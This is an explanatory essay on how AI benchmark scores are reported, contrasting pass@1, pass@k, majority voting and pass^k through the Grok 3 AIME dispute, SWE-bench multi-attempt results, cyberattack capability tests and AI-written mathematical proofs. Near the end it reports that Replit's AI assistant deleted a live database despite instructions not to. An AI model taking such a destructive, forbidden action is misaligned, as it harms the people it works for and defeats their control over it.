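In February 2025, similar shading led to a public argument. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had just announced a reasoning model called Grok 3 and a cheaper version, Grok 3 mini. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports that Grok 3 scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, an exam released a week earlier, and labels the score "cons@64", meaning a majority vote of 64 samples. The next sentence gives scores of 84.6% on GPQA and 79.4% on a programming benchmark without that label.

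Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* lists the scores behind the dispute. The score for OpenAI's o3-mini came from MathArena, which independently tests models on math contests.

| Model | AIME 2025, one sample | AIME 2025, vote of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.6% | absent from xAI's chart |

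xAI's claim to lead rested on comparing its voted scores with o3-mini's single-sample score. With one sample each, o3-mini beat both Grok models.

The ranking of xAI's own models even depends on the measure. Grok 3 mini was right more often on a single try, but Grok 3 did better in the vote, so Grok 3's most common answer must have been right on more questions. These differences are also small, since the gap between 93.3% and 86.6% is one question in fifteen.

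In a post on X on 20 February, Boris Power, who worked on applied research at OpenAI, accused the Grok team of having incentives to "cheat and deceive in evals". He claimed that o3-mini was better on every evaluation, though he also called Grok 3 "genuinely a decent model". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied, "We just used the same method you guys used", and posted a chart of AIME 2024 scores. LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) reproduces both posts and reports an OpenAI employee's complaint that xAI's chart left out o3-mini's score with a majority vote over 64 samples.

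Babuschkin was right that OpenAI had published charts of this kind. Besides the o1 announcement, OpenAI (2025) used shading to show 64-sample votes when it launched o3-mini that January. Data Phoenix argues that OpenAI was making a different point, that one sample from the new o3-mini could beat a vote among samples from the older o1. That comparison put the model OpenAI was promoting at a disadvantage, whereas xAI's gave its own model the advantage. Babuschkin's defence therefore justifies publishing voted scores, but not leaving out the competitor's.

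Power's claim that o3-mini was better than Grok 3 on every evaluation was probably too broad. According to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini at high effort on AIME 2024, GPQA and the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. The claim is therefore wrong if Power meant the whole Grok 3 family.

### An uneven comparison and an uncertain product

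The dispute combined the complaint that xAI compared different measures with the complaint that users might not get the setting behind the 93.3%. Either could be true without the other. A company could publish voted scores for every model but not offer voting to users, or it could sell a product that uses voting and compare its scores with a competitor's single-sample scores.

The simplest remedy for an uneven comparison is to publish both scores for every model. A table that Anthropic supplied with Claude 3.7 Sonnet later that month appears to have done so. R&D World reports that Claude scored 61.3% and 80.0% on AIME 2024, while Grok 3 scored 83.9% and 93.3%, leading on both measures. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* also reports that o4-mini scored 99.5% on AIME 2025 with one sample and 100% with a vote among eight samples. The model could run Python code, and OpenAI warned against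 comparing these results with those of models without tools.

Matching the number of samples may not make a comparison fair, and some participants in the Grok dispute argued that it also had to account for the computing budget. One of them, who posts as Teortaxes, thought o3-mini's "pass@1" deserved more scrutiny because of the computation behind it. A model set to high effort can check its work several times within one sample, as o3 did on contest problems, so tokens or price per question would be a better basis for comparison.

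If xAI had sold a mode that took a majority vote over 64 answers, and OpenAI had sold only single answers from o3-mini, it would have been reasonable to compare the two products' scores, 93.3% and 86.6%, provided that xAI gave the price of each. The objection to the comparison therefore depends partly on what users could get.

xAI's announcement doesn't state whether the Think button triggers a vote. It tells users to "press the Think button" and says the model reasons for anywhere from a few seconds to several minutes. Data Phoenix mentions reports of a second mode, "Big Brain", that uses more computation. *Grok 3 Scales Up* describes the extra computation behind the top scores as "unspecified". If Think drew one sample, the relevant score for subscribers who pressed it was 77.3%.

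Early users could tell that the mode was good, but they couldn't settle a difference of 16 points. *Go Grok Yourself*, a launch-week blog post, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who spent about two hours with Grok 3 and placed its thinking mode at around the level of OpenAI's o1-pro. He added that this was a quick check and that real evaluations were still needed. The post also notes that xAI had published no model card, the document in which developers usually describe a model and its tests.

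Customers can build a vote much more easily than a scoring model. Anyone who can send a question to a model 64 times needs only a few lines of code to count the answers, whereas customers had no access to Anthropic's internal scoring model for Claude Opus 4. But at launch no one outside xAI could use Grok 3 through an API, which lets a program send questions automatically, and xAI promised one only "in the coming weeks". With an API, a customer could build the voting system that scored 93.3%, at about 64 times the price of one answer. That score would still not apply to the Think button unless the button ran the same vote.

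### Products that run several attempts at once

A few days later, Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) addressed the same issue more directly by distinguishing serial computation, where a model writes a longer chain of reasoning, from parallel computation, where it writes several chains and something selects among them. Developers using Claude 3.7 Sonnet could control the length of the chain by setting a "thinking budget". On mathematics questions, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of thinking tokens, so each doubling brought roughly the same gain.

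Anthropic reported a GPQA score of 84.8% with parallel computation, using the equivalent of 256 samples and a trained scoring model. Its charts show how the majority vote, the scoring model's choice and pass@N change as the number of samples grows. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* points out that only the vote and the scoring model select an answer. Anthropic also stated that parallel sampling "isn't available in our newly-deployed model". Readers could therefore tell that 84.8% was a laboratory result and that the product's score was lower.

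In July 2025, xAI began selling a parallel system called Grok 4 Heavy. According to Scientific American, the subscription that included it cost $300 a month, compared with $30 for the regular version of Grok 4, and came with multiple agents and research tools. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult academic questions, Grok 4 scored 25.4% without tools and 38.6% with them, while Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4%.

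Selling the mode largely answers the complaint about availability, but it doesn't show how much the extra agents contribute. The gap between 44.4% and 25.4% is 19 points, but tools alone account for about 13 of them. If Heavy used the same tools, running several agents added about 6 points. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities* gives a more independent measure, a combined score on several mathematics competitions, with 88% for Grok 4 and 85% for the previous leaders. But that score is for Grok 4 itself, so it doesn't show what the more expensive subscription adds.

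A description such as "multiple agents" also doesn't specify how the system reaches one answer. The agents could vote, one of them could judge the others' answers, or they could exchange drafts and write a new answer together. The method matters to someone who wants help with a legal argument or an essay, because voting works on exams, where agents can give the same final answer, but not on pages of prose, where there are no matching answers to count. Merging drafts could improve an essay too, but a high exam score would be weak evidence that it does.

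Asking Grok 4 Heavy may not tell customers how it combines its agents' answers. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, relays an anonymous user's report that it would not reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Regular Grok 4 had no such block. One anonymous report is weak evidence, and the system prompt might not explain how the answers are combined.

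Google's Gemini Deep Think and OpenAI's Pro modes raise the same question, since they offer extra computation on hard problems. A developer could reduce the number of attempts to save money without renaming the mode, so the name doesn't prove that the developer tested the version it now sells. Buyers need the settings used in the test and an assurance that the product still uses them.

When testing for dangerous abilities, developers have used pass@k, a more generous measure than voting. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that Anthropic reported pass@30 and OpenAI pass@12 on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a computer system and find a hidden piece of text. A vote would understate the danger here, because an attacker who finds the text on one attempt out of thirty knows that the attempt worked.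 Anthropic also reported pass@5 on some long virology questions, where a user without expertise might be unable to tell which of five answers was right. For those questions, pass@5 sets an upper limit on what such a user could obtain, which makes it a cautious figure for a safety test, though it would be misleading in an advertisement.

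## What pass@1 and pass@k each describe

The right measure for a claim depends on how people will use the model. Pass@1 describes the chance of success for someone who asks once and takes the answer. Pass@k describes it for someone who can collect k answers, check them easily and keep a right one. A business that must run the same job successfully every night needs a different measure. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) proposed one, *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), which is the chance that all k attempts at a task succeed.

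If a system gets a task right 80% of the time and tries it eight times, all eight attempts fail with probability 0.2^8, about one in 400,000, so pass@8 is above 99.99%. All eight succeed with probability 0.8^8, so pass^8 is 17%. A programmer with a reliable test could treat the system as almost perfect at this task, but a firm that needed eight successful runs in a row would fail to get them about five times out of six.

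### One success or eight in a row

Pass^k, like pass@k, can differ between systems with the same average pass@1, depending on whether the failures keep falling on the same tasks.

| System | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has an 80% chance on every task | 80% | over 99.99% | 17% |
| Always solves four tasks in five and never solves the fifth | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Retrying does not help with the second system, but its owner can learn which tasks to give it, whereas the owner of the first can never be sure that any single run will succeed.

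τ-bench tests customer-service agents, which are language models that can look up and change a company's records. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in the one state that the customer's wishes and the company's policy allow, and if it has told the customer the required facts. Each conversation goes differently even when the request is the same, because both sides are sampled.

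GPT-4o, one of the strongest models at the time, succeeded on about 61% of the retail tasks and 35% of the airline tasks in a single attempt. Its pass^8 on the retail tasks was about 25%. If every retail task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61^8), so GPT-4o must have handled some requests correctly nearly every time.

The 2% figure is still useful as a rough estimate of the chance that GPT-4o would satisfy eight customers with *different* requests, drawn at random from the benchmark. Pass^8 concerns eight attempts at the same request, so a manager who read 25% as the chance of satisfying eight different customers would be far too optimistic.

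Yao and colleagues estimate pass^k by the same method as pass@k. If c of a task's n runs succeed, the estimate is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^3 is 56/120, or 47%. Cubing the measured 80% would give 51%, and this shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average.

Pass@k would describe very little in this setting. Under the retail policy, an agent can exchange a delivered order only once, so it can't make seven more attempts after a wrong exchange. Using pass@k assumes that a failed attempt does no damage and leaves the task as it was, which is true of drafting a program but not of making a payment or deleting a file.

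*SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts these customer-service tests to Southeast Asian languages, separates consistency from ability by reporting both pass@1 and the ratio of pass^3 to pass@1. This ratio can be read as the chance that, after one success on a task, the next two runs also succeed. For GPT-4o's retail results, the ratio of pass^8 to pass@1 is 25/61, or about 41%.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency without rewarding success. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, it scores (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Used alone, this score would be a poor way to choose an agent, but it detects unpredictability that an average doesn't show. Across 15 models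 and two benchmarks, they found that an overall reliability score, which includes this measure, had improved only slightly over two years of releases, while accuracy had risen much more.

### 56% against a record of 43%

Disputes over reporting usually start when someone compares a pass@k score with a pass@1 score. In 2024, Brown and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a cheap open model, up to 250 separate attempts at each of the 300 bug reports in SWE-bench Lite. The model fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt, and at least one of 250 attempts succeeded on 56%. The paper's abstract describes this as outperforming the single-attempt record of 43%, held by a system that combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

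The record-holder submitted one patch per bug, which was scored with the benchmark's tests. DeepSeek generated 250 patches per bug, and a bug counted as solved if any of them passed the same tests. The tests were therefore used to both select and score DeepSeek's patches, but only to score the record-holder's.

Brown and colleagues argue that on tasks with automatic checks, higher coverage directly raises the success rate. That holds for a programmer who already has a test that exposes the bug, but Martinez and Franch (2025) point out that developers usually have no such test when someone reports a bug. They consider SWE-bench more realistic than the older benchmark Defects4J because Defects4J supplies tests that expose each bug and SWE-bench doesn't. For most people with a bug to fix, the 56% therefore relies on oracle selection.

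Brown and colleagues report a cost of $0.0072 per attempt, so 250 attempts would cost only $1.80 per bug, or $540 for the whole set. A team with a good test for each bug could have reached the 56% for that price, but a team without such tests would have had to read 250 patches for each bug.

The benchmark's tests were also unreliable on 11.3% of the problems, where running them again on the same patch could give a different result. For two bugs, the correct output was a Python set, which has no fixed order, and some of the model's patches passed only when the items came out in the expected order. More attempts give such patches more chances to pass. Brown and colleagues repeated the analysis without the affected problems and got similar results, so unreliable tests don't explain the rise to 56%.

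CodeMonkeys, a later Stanford system, had to choose among its candidate repairs itself, using the vote with its own test scripts described earlier. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab reports that CodeMonkeys fixed 57.4% of the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified for about $2,300, or $4.60 per bug attempted. Part of that money pays for a model to read every file in the project and find the relevant ones, a cost shared by all the attempts at a bug.

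The 56% figure is the share of bugs for which at least one of 250 patches was correct. The 57.4% figure is the share for which the patch CodeMonkeys submitted was correct, so a user without tests could expect a similar rate on similar bugs. The two figures can't be used to rank the systems, because SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified contain different bugs. Anyone comparing against a single-attempt record should use a figure of the second kind and give the cost beside it.

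### Five tries and parallel attempts

Companies have also reported SWE-bench scores that involve several attempts, and what those scores mean often depends on the details of the test setup. In *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, OpenAI states that every model had "5 tries to generate a candidate patch" on SWE-bench Verified and was marked wrong if it failed after five. OpenAI averaged the results over three trials.

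The paper doesn't specify what counts as a failed try. It could mean the model produced no usable patch, perhaps because it ran out of steps or wrote a file in the wrong format. A product could retry in that case without using the hidden tests, and the score would be close to an ordinary pass@1. If a failed try means a patch that failed the hidden tests, the score is a pass@5. OpenAI writes that it used no specialised strategy for this benchmark, which makes the first reading more likely.

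The difference could be large. If all the bugs were equally hard, a model with a 30% chance on each try would score 83% under the second reading. OpenAI treated its own models alike, so the difference matters less for the paper's comparison between them, in which o3 beat o1 by 22.8 points, than for a comparison with another company's score.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* reports the "high compute" scores described earlier more clearly. It lists them separately from the single-attempt scores and explains in an appendix how Anthropic selected the patches, so readers can tell that the higher scores are best-of-n results rather than pass@k.

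Other notes in the same appendix affect comparisons. Anthropic scored its models on all 500 problems but took OpenAI's scores from a subset of 477. A model that scored 70% on the subset could score anywhere from 67% to 71% on the full set, depending on its results on the other 23 problems. For each benchmark, Anthropic also reported the higher of its scores with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering. This is a minor case of choosing the procedure after seeing the results, and it does little harm because the notes list the setting used for each score and customers can choose the same one.

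For τ-bench, Anthropic encouraged the model to write down its reasoning, through instructions added to the airline and retail policies, and raised the step limit from 30 to 100. The higher limit probably mattered little, since most runs finished within 30 steps and only one went above 50. The added instructions are part of the tested system, so a company that leaves them out may get a different success rate.

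Verdent, which sells a coding agent, defends pass@3 as a reflection of how its customers work. According to its *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report*, people who program by chatting with an AI often try something, undo it and try again. The company therefore counts a bug as fixed if any of three consecutive attempts succeeds.

Three attempts is a realistic number, and many people do work this way. But a customer has to notice that the first patch is wrong before asking for a second, whereas Verdent's calculation uses hidden tests to identify wrong patches without error. A customer who accepts a plausible but faulty patch won't ask for another, so the success rate customers get lies somewhere between pass@1 and pass@3, depending on how well they check.

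### What a high pass@k is good for

Few users will get a success rate as high as pass@k, but comparing it with the success rate of the selected answer can help developers tell whether a better selector would help. Pass@1 alone doesn't show this. When pass@k is much higher, the generator is producing right answers that the selector fails to choose, so developers can try a better test or scoring model without retraining the generator. When the two rates are close and both are low, a better selector can't help much.

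Pass@k also helps developers plan. Brown and colleagues found that coverage curves within a model family tend to have the same shape when plotted against the number of samples on a logarithmic scale. Raising coverage from one given level to another therefore takes roughly the same multiple of samples for a small model as for a large one. A developer can use this to work out how many extra samples the smaller model needs to match the larger one, and compare the costs.

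In training, someone does have the answer key. Le and colleagues, whose main result is a rise in pass@32, use a method that samples a group of answers to each practice question, eight in their experiments, and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the question. With right-or-wrong scoring, the chance that the model learns something from a question is therefore pass@8 minus pass^8. That chance is 83% for a question the model gets right 80% of the time, and 34% for one it gets right 5% of the time. A higher pass@k on hard questions gives the model more to learn from, whether or not it makes the model immediately more useful to customers.

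Pass@k doesn't describe any way of using a model when no one could check the samples. Brown and colleagues tested Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards, on MATH competition problems. With one sample per problem, it answered 0.27% of them correctly. With 10,000 samples per problem, at least one answer was correct for 57% of them. To benefit from those correct answers, someone would have to find each one among 10,000 answers, nearly all of them wrong, and anyone who could do so by looking would already know the answer. Whether such a score is evidence of any mathematical ability is a separate question.

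### What most users get

The case for pass@1 is that most people ask once and read one answer. They have no test suite, and checking the answer may take nearly as long as doing the work themselves. A developer who leads with pass@k is advertising a result these users could get only by generating several answers and finding a correct one themselves, which is the hard part.

OpenAI's paper also reports results on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 programming projects that span several files. The projects come with no public tests, which OpenAI says prevented it from using hand-made selection methods. The paper reports a pass@1 of 63.92% for o1. On average, o1's programs passed a higher share of the tests, 75.80%, which suggests that some of the failed programs came close to passing. Pass@1 can therefore understate a model's value to a programmer who is willing to edit the result, though it is the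 right figure for one who isn't.

Some evaluators now publish all three measures. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) describes a July update to a benchmark for coding agents in which every agent attempts every task three times. The leaderboard gives pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3. Its main score counts only "tasteful" solutions, which must pass the tests and also meet code quality standards, as judged by a panel of language models.

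Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied for first place with a pass@1 of 34.7%, or 33 of 95 tasks. Only 13 tasks were solved by all three models, while 55 were solved by at least one. Someone with access to all three who could recognise a tasteful solution would therefore have had one for 58% of the tasks, compared with about a third from accepting a single model's first attempt.

Ehrenberg used pass@3 to break the tie, which put Fable 5 first, and Fable 5 also led on pass^3. This is a little surprising, because when models have the same pass@1, the one that scores higher on one measure tends to score lower on the other. With two attempts, the differences are equal and opposite, since pass@2 and pass^2 always add up to twice pass@1. With three, a model can lead on both, but with only three runs on 95 tasks, the result could be due to chance.

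Prices change the ranking for some users. Fable 5's output cost $2.98 per task on average and GPT-5.6 Sol's cost $0.99, so three attempts from Sol cost about as much as one from Fable. A programmer who can pick out the good solution should compare Sol's pass@3 with Fable's pass@1. Sol does at least as well in that comparison, because the two models are level at pass@1 and extra attempts never lower coverage. Someone who needs the same task to succeed on every run still has a reason to pay for Fable.

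Pass@k now adds little to pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 5 was first on an archived leaderboard on 1 September 2026 with 97.0%, so further attempts could gain at most three percentage points. Its pass^8 could still be anywhere from 78%, if every task carried the same risk of failure, to 97%, if the model always failed the same tasks. As models approach full marks on a single attempt, a buyer learns more about reliability than about new abilities by repeating the tasks.

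### When the user supplies the filter

A developer controls the selector in its own product, but not what customers do with the answers. Anyone with API access to a model can ask it the same question a hundred times and apply their own filter. For users with a good filter, such as a private test suite, a single-answer score understates what they can get from the model.

The same is true of people who want to do harm. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a computer network in three of ten attempts, a pass@1 of 30%. For the same ten runs, the usual formulas give a pass@3 of 71%, a pass@5 of 92% and a pass^3 of less than 1%.

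A security company deciding whether to sell the model as an automatic tester of its clients' networks would care most about the 30%, and about the very low pass^3 if clients expected dependable results. A government asking whether the model could help someone carry out such an attack would look at the 71% and 92%, because an intruder can tell when an attempt has worked. With only ten runs, the true pass@1 could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%, and the other estimates are just as uncertain.

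Retries may be harder outside a simulation. A test network can be reset after each failure, while a real attack that fails may alert the defenders and make the next attempt less likely to work. Treating repeated attempts against one target as independent could therefore exaggerate the danger. But an attacker may have thousands of possible targets and can move on after a failure, in which case some attacks would succeed even with a low pass@1.

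Product claims describe what a customer can expect on a typical attempt, but safety claims need a different number because they usually assert that something *won't* happen. If a model helps with an attack once in a hundred attempts, and the attacker can make several hundred, the claim that the model can't help is false. At a 1% success rate, an evaluator who makes ten attempts will see no successes 90% of the time, while an attacker who makes 300 will succeed at least once 95% of the time. A report of no successes is therefore of little use unless it states how many attempts the evaluator made and how many a realistic attacker could make.

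This doesn't justify choosing k as large as possible. The conditions on information and budget still apply, but to the attacker instead of the customer. If the attacker couldn't tell a working answer from a useless one, pass@k is again only an upper limit. Evaluators may still prefer that limit when they can't estimate the attacker's skill, since an unnecessary safeguard usually does less harm than a missed danger. They should then present it as a limit, not a forecast.

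An agent can also cause harm when nobody is misusing it. Rabanser and colleagues mention that the AI assistant of Replit, a programming platform, deleted a live database despite instructions not to. For such accidents, the relevant figure is the chance that *every* run is safe, which is pass^k with safe behaviour counted as success. An agent that behaves safely in 99% of its runs has about a 63% chance of at least one unsafe run in a hundred. A company that deploys such an agent thousands of times a day will see failures that are very unlikely for any one customer. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide a rare catastrophe among many uneventful runs.

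## Mathematical results selected by human experts

Research mathematics has few automatic filters for AI output. A new proof may fill many pages of prose, which majority voting and proof checkers can't handle directly. Usually a mathematician reads the model's output and decides which parts are worth publishing. Experts can catch errors that no test suite would, but they are slow and expensive, and people who use a company's product don't have its experts to check the output.

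### Correct proofs and success rates

A company that announces an AI-written proof may be claiming that this proof is correct (an *existence claim*) or that its system produces such proofs a certain share of the time (a *rate claim*).

Selecting one proof from many attempts does not weaken the claim that an AI system can produce a correct proof, provided that someone other than the selector checks it. The failed attempts don't make the proof less correct, just as discarded drafts don't make a working program less correct.

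A claim about how often a system succeeds needs much more information. Suppose two companies each publish ten correct proofs. The first gave its system ten problems, once each. The second gave its system a thousand problems, ten times each, and its specialists found only these ten correct proofs in the output. The proofs may be equally good, but the first system solved every problem it tried, while the second solved 1% of its problems and succeeded in one attempt in a thousand. A mathematician who wanted to use either system would need to know how many problems it tried, how many times it tried each one, at what cost, and how much expertise it took to find the good proofs.

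Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős set, from September 2026, contains 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. With a fixed budget of $300 or 72 hours per problem, GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%. Across all attempts it reportedly solved five, at a cost of more than $220,000. The fixed budget allowed at most $20,400 for the whole set, so solving two and a half times as many problems took more than ten times the spending. If all five proofs are correct, each shows equally well that GPT-6 Astra can solve that problem. But a mathematician with $300 and one similar problem should expect a 3% chance of getting a solution.

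### Expert help in the first round of First Proof

In the First Proof project, mathematicians test AI on problems from their own unpublished research. On 5 February 2026 the organisers posted ten lemmas (small theorems used to prove larger ones) and gave anyone a week to solve them with AI. Their paper, *First Proof* (2026), describes the aim as finding out what AI systems can do "on their own, without an expert in the loop".

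The organisers also tested AI models on the problems. According to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*, the models wrote confident proofs for all ten problems, but only those for the ninth and tenth were correct. A nearly identical proof of the ninth already existed. A reader who couldn't judge the proofs could not have told which two were correct.

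OpenAI posted attempts at all ten problems on 14 February, from an internal model still in training. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that six had a high chance of being correct. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reduced the number to five. The company withdrew its claim about problem 2 after reading the organisers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians.

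OpenAI disclosed how much its staff had intervened. For some problems it presented "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". Staff sometimes suggested that the model retry a strategy that had looked promising earlier, and for some attempts they asked it to expand or clarify parts of a proof after experts had commented. They also passed work back and forth between the model and ChatGPT to verify it and improve the writing. OpenAI acknowledged that this "fast sprint" was not a properly controlled evaluation.

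An expert who picks the best of several finished proofs adds nothing to any of them. But if the expert suggests a strategy to the model, the proof depends partly on the expert's judgement about what is likely to work, even if the model thought of the strategy first. That matters when judging whether an AI could have found the proof without help, though not when judging whether the proof is correct.

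The five proofs don't give a success rate either, because the number of tries is given only as "a few attempts" and the model kept changing. James R. Lee, a researcher at OpenAI, recalled that an early version solved problems 9 and 10 and that later versions solved at least three more. He credited the training, but by then staff had also seen more attempts and could suggest strategies based on them. OpenAI's five proofs, compared with the organisers' two, could reflect a better model, more attempts or expert help, and the available record doesn't show how much each contributed.

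OpenAI's staff judged six proofs likely to be correct, and at least one, the proof for Problem 2, was wrong. This gives only a rough idea of how reliable the human filter was, because six proofs are too few to estimate an error rate. People outside the company helped find the error within a week, which is why an independent check matters even when the selectors are professional researchers.

### What changed when the organisers ran the systems

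For the second batch, in June 2026, the organisers removed the human selector. They ran every system themselves on computers they controlled (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Each system received ten new problems and had 24 hours to return its proofs, with no further interaction. The organisers accepted only systems built on publicly available models, and they published the code, logs and costs.

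Thirty mathematicians then graded 39 solutions. The organisers replaced the systems' names with random animal names and assigned two or three referees to each solution. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The experts in this round acted as scorers, after each system had selected its submissions.

One entry was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. The other three were *harnesses*, programs that call one or more models repeatedly and check their work. Teams from UCLA and Princeton each built one, and a team from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University built the third, ProofCouncil.

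ProofCouncil did best, solving six of ten problems (Castelvecchi, 2026, *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*). ChatGPT wrote its answers, and an "advisory council" of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini vetted or improved them. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* reports that the main model could also consult the council when it was stuck. The council therefore both filtered answers and helped produce them, and the score doesn't show how much each role contributed. But no person chose among the answers, and the council runs whenever someone uses the program. The team had tuned the system beforehand on about 30 problems that other mathematicians sent in, so they didn't adjust the filter to the ten test problems.

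Even with expert referees, the scores aren't exact. Scientific American gives ProofCouncil six or seven out of ten and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro four or five, because some proofs fell on the border between minor and major revisions. Referees sometimes disagreed, and *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which used their reports to test automatic graders, kept only solutions on which they agreed. With only ten problems, a score of six is also consistent with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%.

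Seven of the ten problems were each solved by at least one of the four systems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey with nine authors who worked on the UCLA entry, warns that this is not a 70% score for any one system. The figure resembles pass@k, with different systems in place of repeated samples from one system and the referees picking out the good proofs.

Unlike the February results, the June design supports a claim about success rate. *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI*, by Moskowitz, reports that ProofCouncil cost $3,186 for ten problems, or about $320 each. Someone who spent that much on a similar problem would have roughly a six in ten chance of getting a correct proof, subject to the wide margin above. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cost $117 for all ten, so ProofCouncil cost 27 times as much and solved about two more.

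The phrase "similar problems" matters because the organisers selected the problems as well. They wanted problems that needed an unusual idea, and they tested candidates on public models with a 30-minute limit. Those models, which included ChatGPT 5.5 at its high settings but not the Pro version, solved none of the final ten. Gilbert gives an insider's account of this stage in *First Proof, Second Proof* and recalls one contributor who found that models could solve his problem once he phrased it suitably. The organisers discarded only two candidates after these tests, but success rates may well be higher on ordinary lemmas than on the final ten.

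The rule on public models also excluded Google's Aletheia and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The benchmark therefore measured what mathematicians could use in June. OpenAI's February proofs gave an early view of a model that wasn't public, so they may have been better than the benchmark for forecasting what would soon be available, despite the human help.

### Nine out of ten in October

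First Proof (2026) announced the results of a third batch on 14 October. The organisers again ran every system without human input, on ten new problems with known proofs of up to 12 pages. They also introduced negative marks, so a system could score higher by submitting no proof than by submitting a wrong one. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores of all five systems, and First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists the models they used.

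| System | Models used | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro, GPT-6 Astra, two Claude models, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

Running all ten problems cost $36 with Astra and $1,888 with ProofCouncil. The council probably helped, but ProofCouncil also had access to Astra Pro, so some of its lead may come from a stronger generator. MerLean also used Astra but solved three fewer problems than Astra alone, so a harness can evidently lower a model's score as well as raise it. Either MerLean's extra steps did harm or it used GPT-6.1 Sol for much of the work.

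Siege withheld five of its ten proofs, and three of the five it submitted were correct. Astra submitted ten proofs, and seven were correct, so Siege's submissions were no more reliable than Astra's despite this selection. The two systems used different models, and five submissions are very few, but a mathematician couldn't safely assume that a proof was correct just because Siege submitted it.

ProofCouncil and OpenAI's entry each solved two more problems than in June, by the organisers' count. That suggests progress, though the problems and the scoring rules had both changed. *From Solvers to Research* advises against combining the two rounds into one success rate.

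### What OpenAI disclosed about its 722 manuscripts

Companies still choose which results to publish from their own research. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI used an internal version to solve several open problems and published "a selection of ten results" in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. OpenAI said finding those ten solutions cost roughly $2,000 in tokens, as quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That is about $200 per solution, but if Astra also failed on some problems, a mathematician would have to pay more than that per solution on average, because the failed attempts cost money too.

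On 6 October 2026, OpenAI made a far larger release and disclosed more about it. It published 722 manuscripts from another unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and that the company also released ten summaries of the model's reasoning and statistics on the number of problems attempted. The model had tried about 4,000 problems.

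CHIP's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, employees picked the results that seemed especially significant to them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results came from one fixed procedure. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* describes nearly all the results as the work of one agent answering one prompt. That description omits how many times OpenAI sent each prompt, and the company's announcement gives the number of problems but doesn't mention repeated attempts.

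The obvious rate is 372 out of 4,000, or 9.3%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) compares this with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. It also reports that OpenAI claims a full solution for only 63% of the 372, which would be about 234 problems, or 6% of the 4,000 tried.

None of these figures is a reliable success rate. The true rate could be higher, because the employees may have left out correct proofs they found uninteresting, or lower, because some published proofs may be wrong. A family can also contain several results, so families and problems may not match one to one.

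The cost figure has the same weakness as Astra's $2,000. If each of the 4,000 problems took three hours of computation, including the failures, the total would be about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours per published family. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that three hours costs $100 to $1,000, which would put the cost per family at about $1,100 to $11,000. The true figure depends on how long the model spent on the problems it failed to solve.

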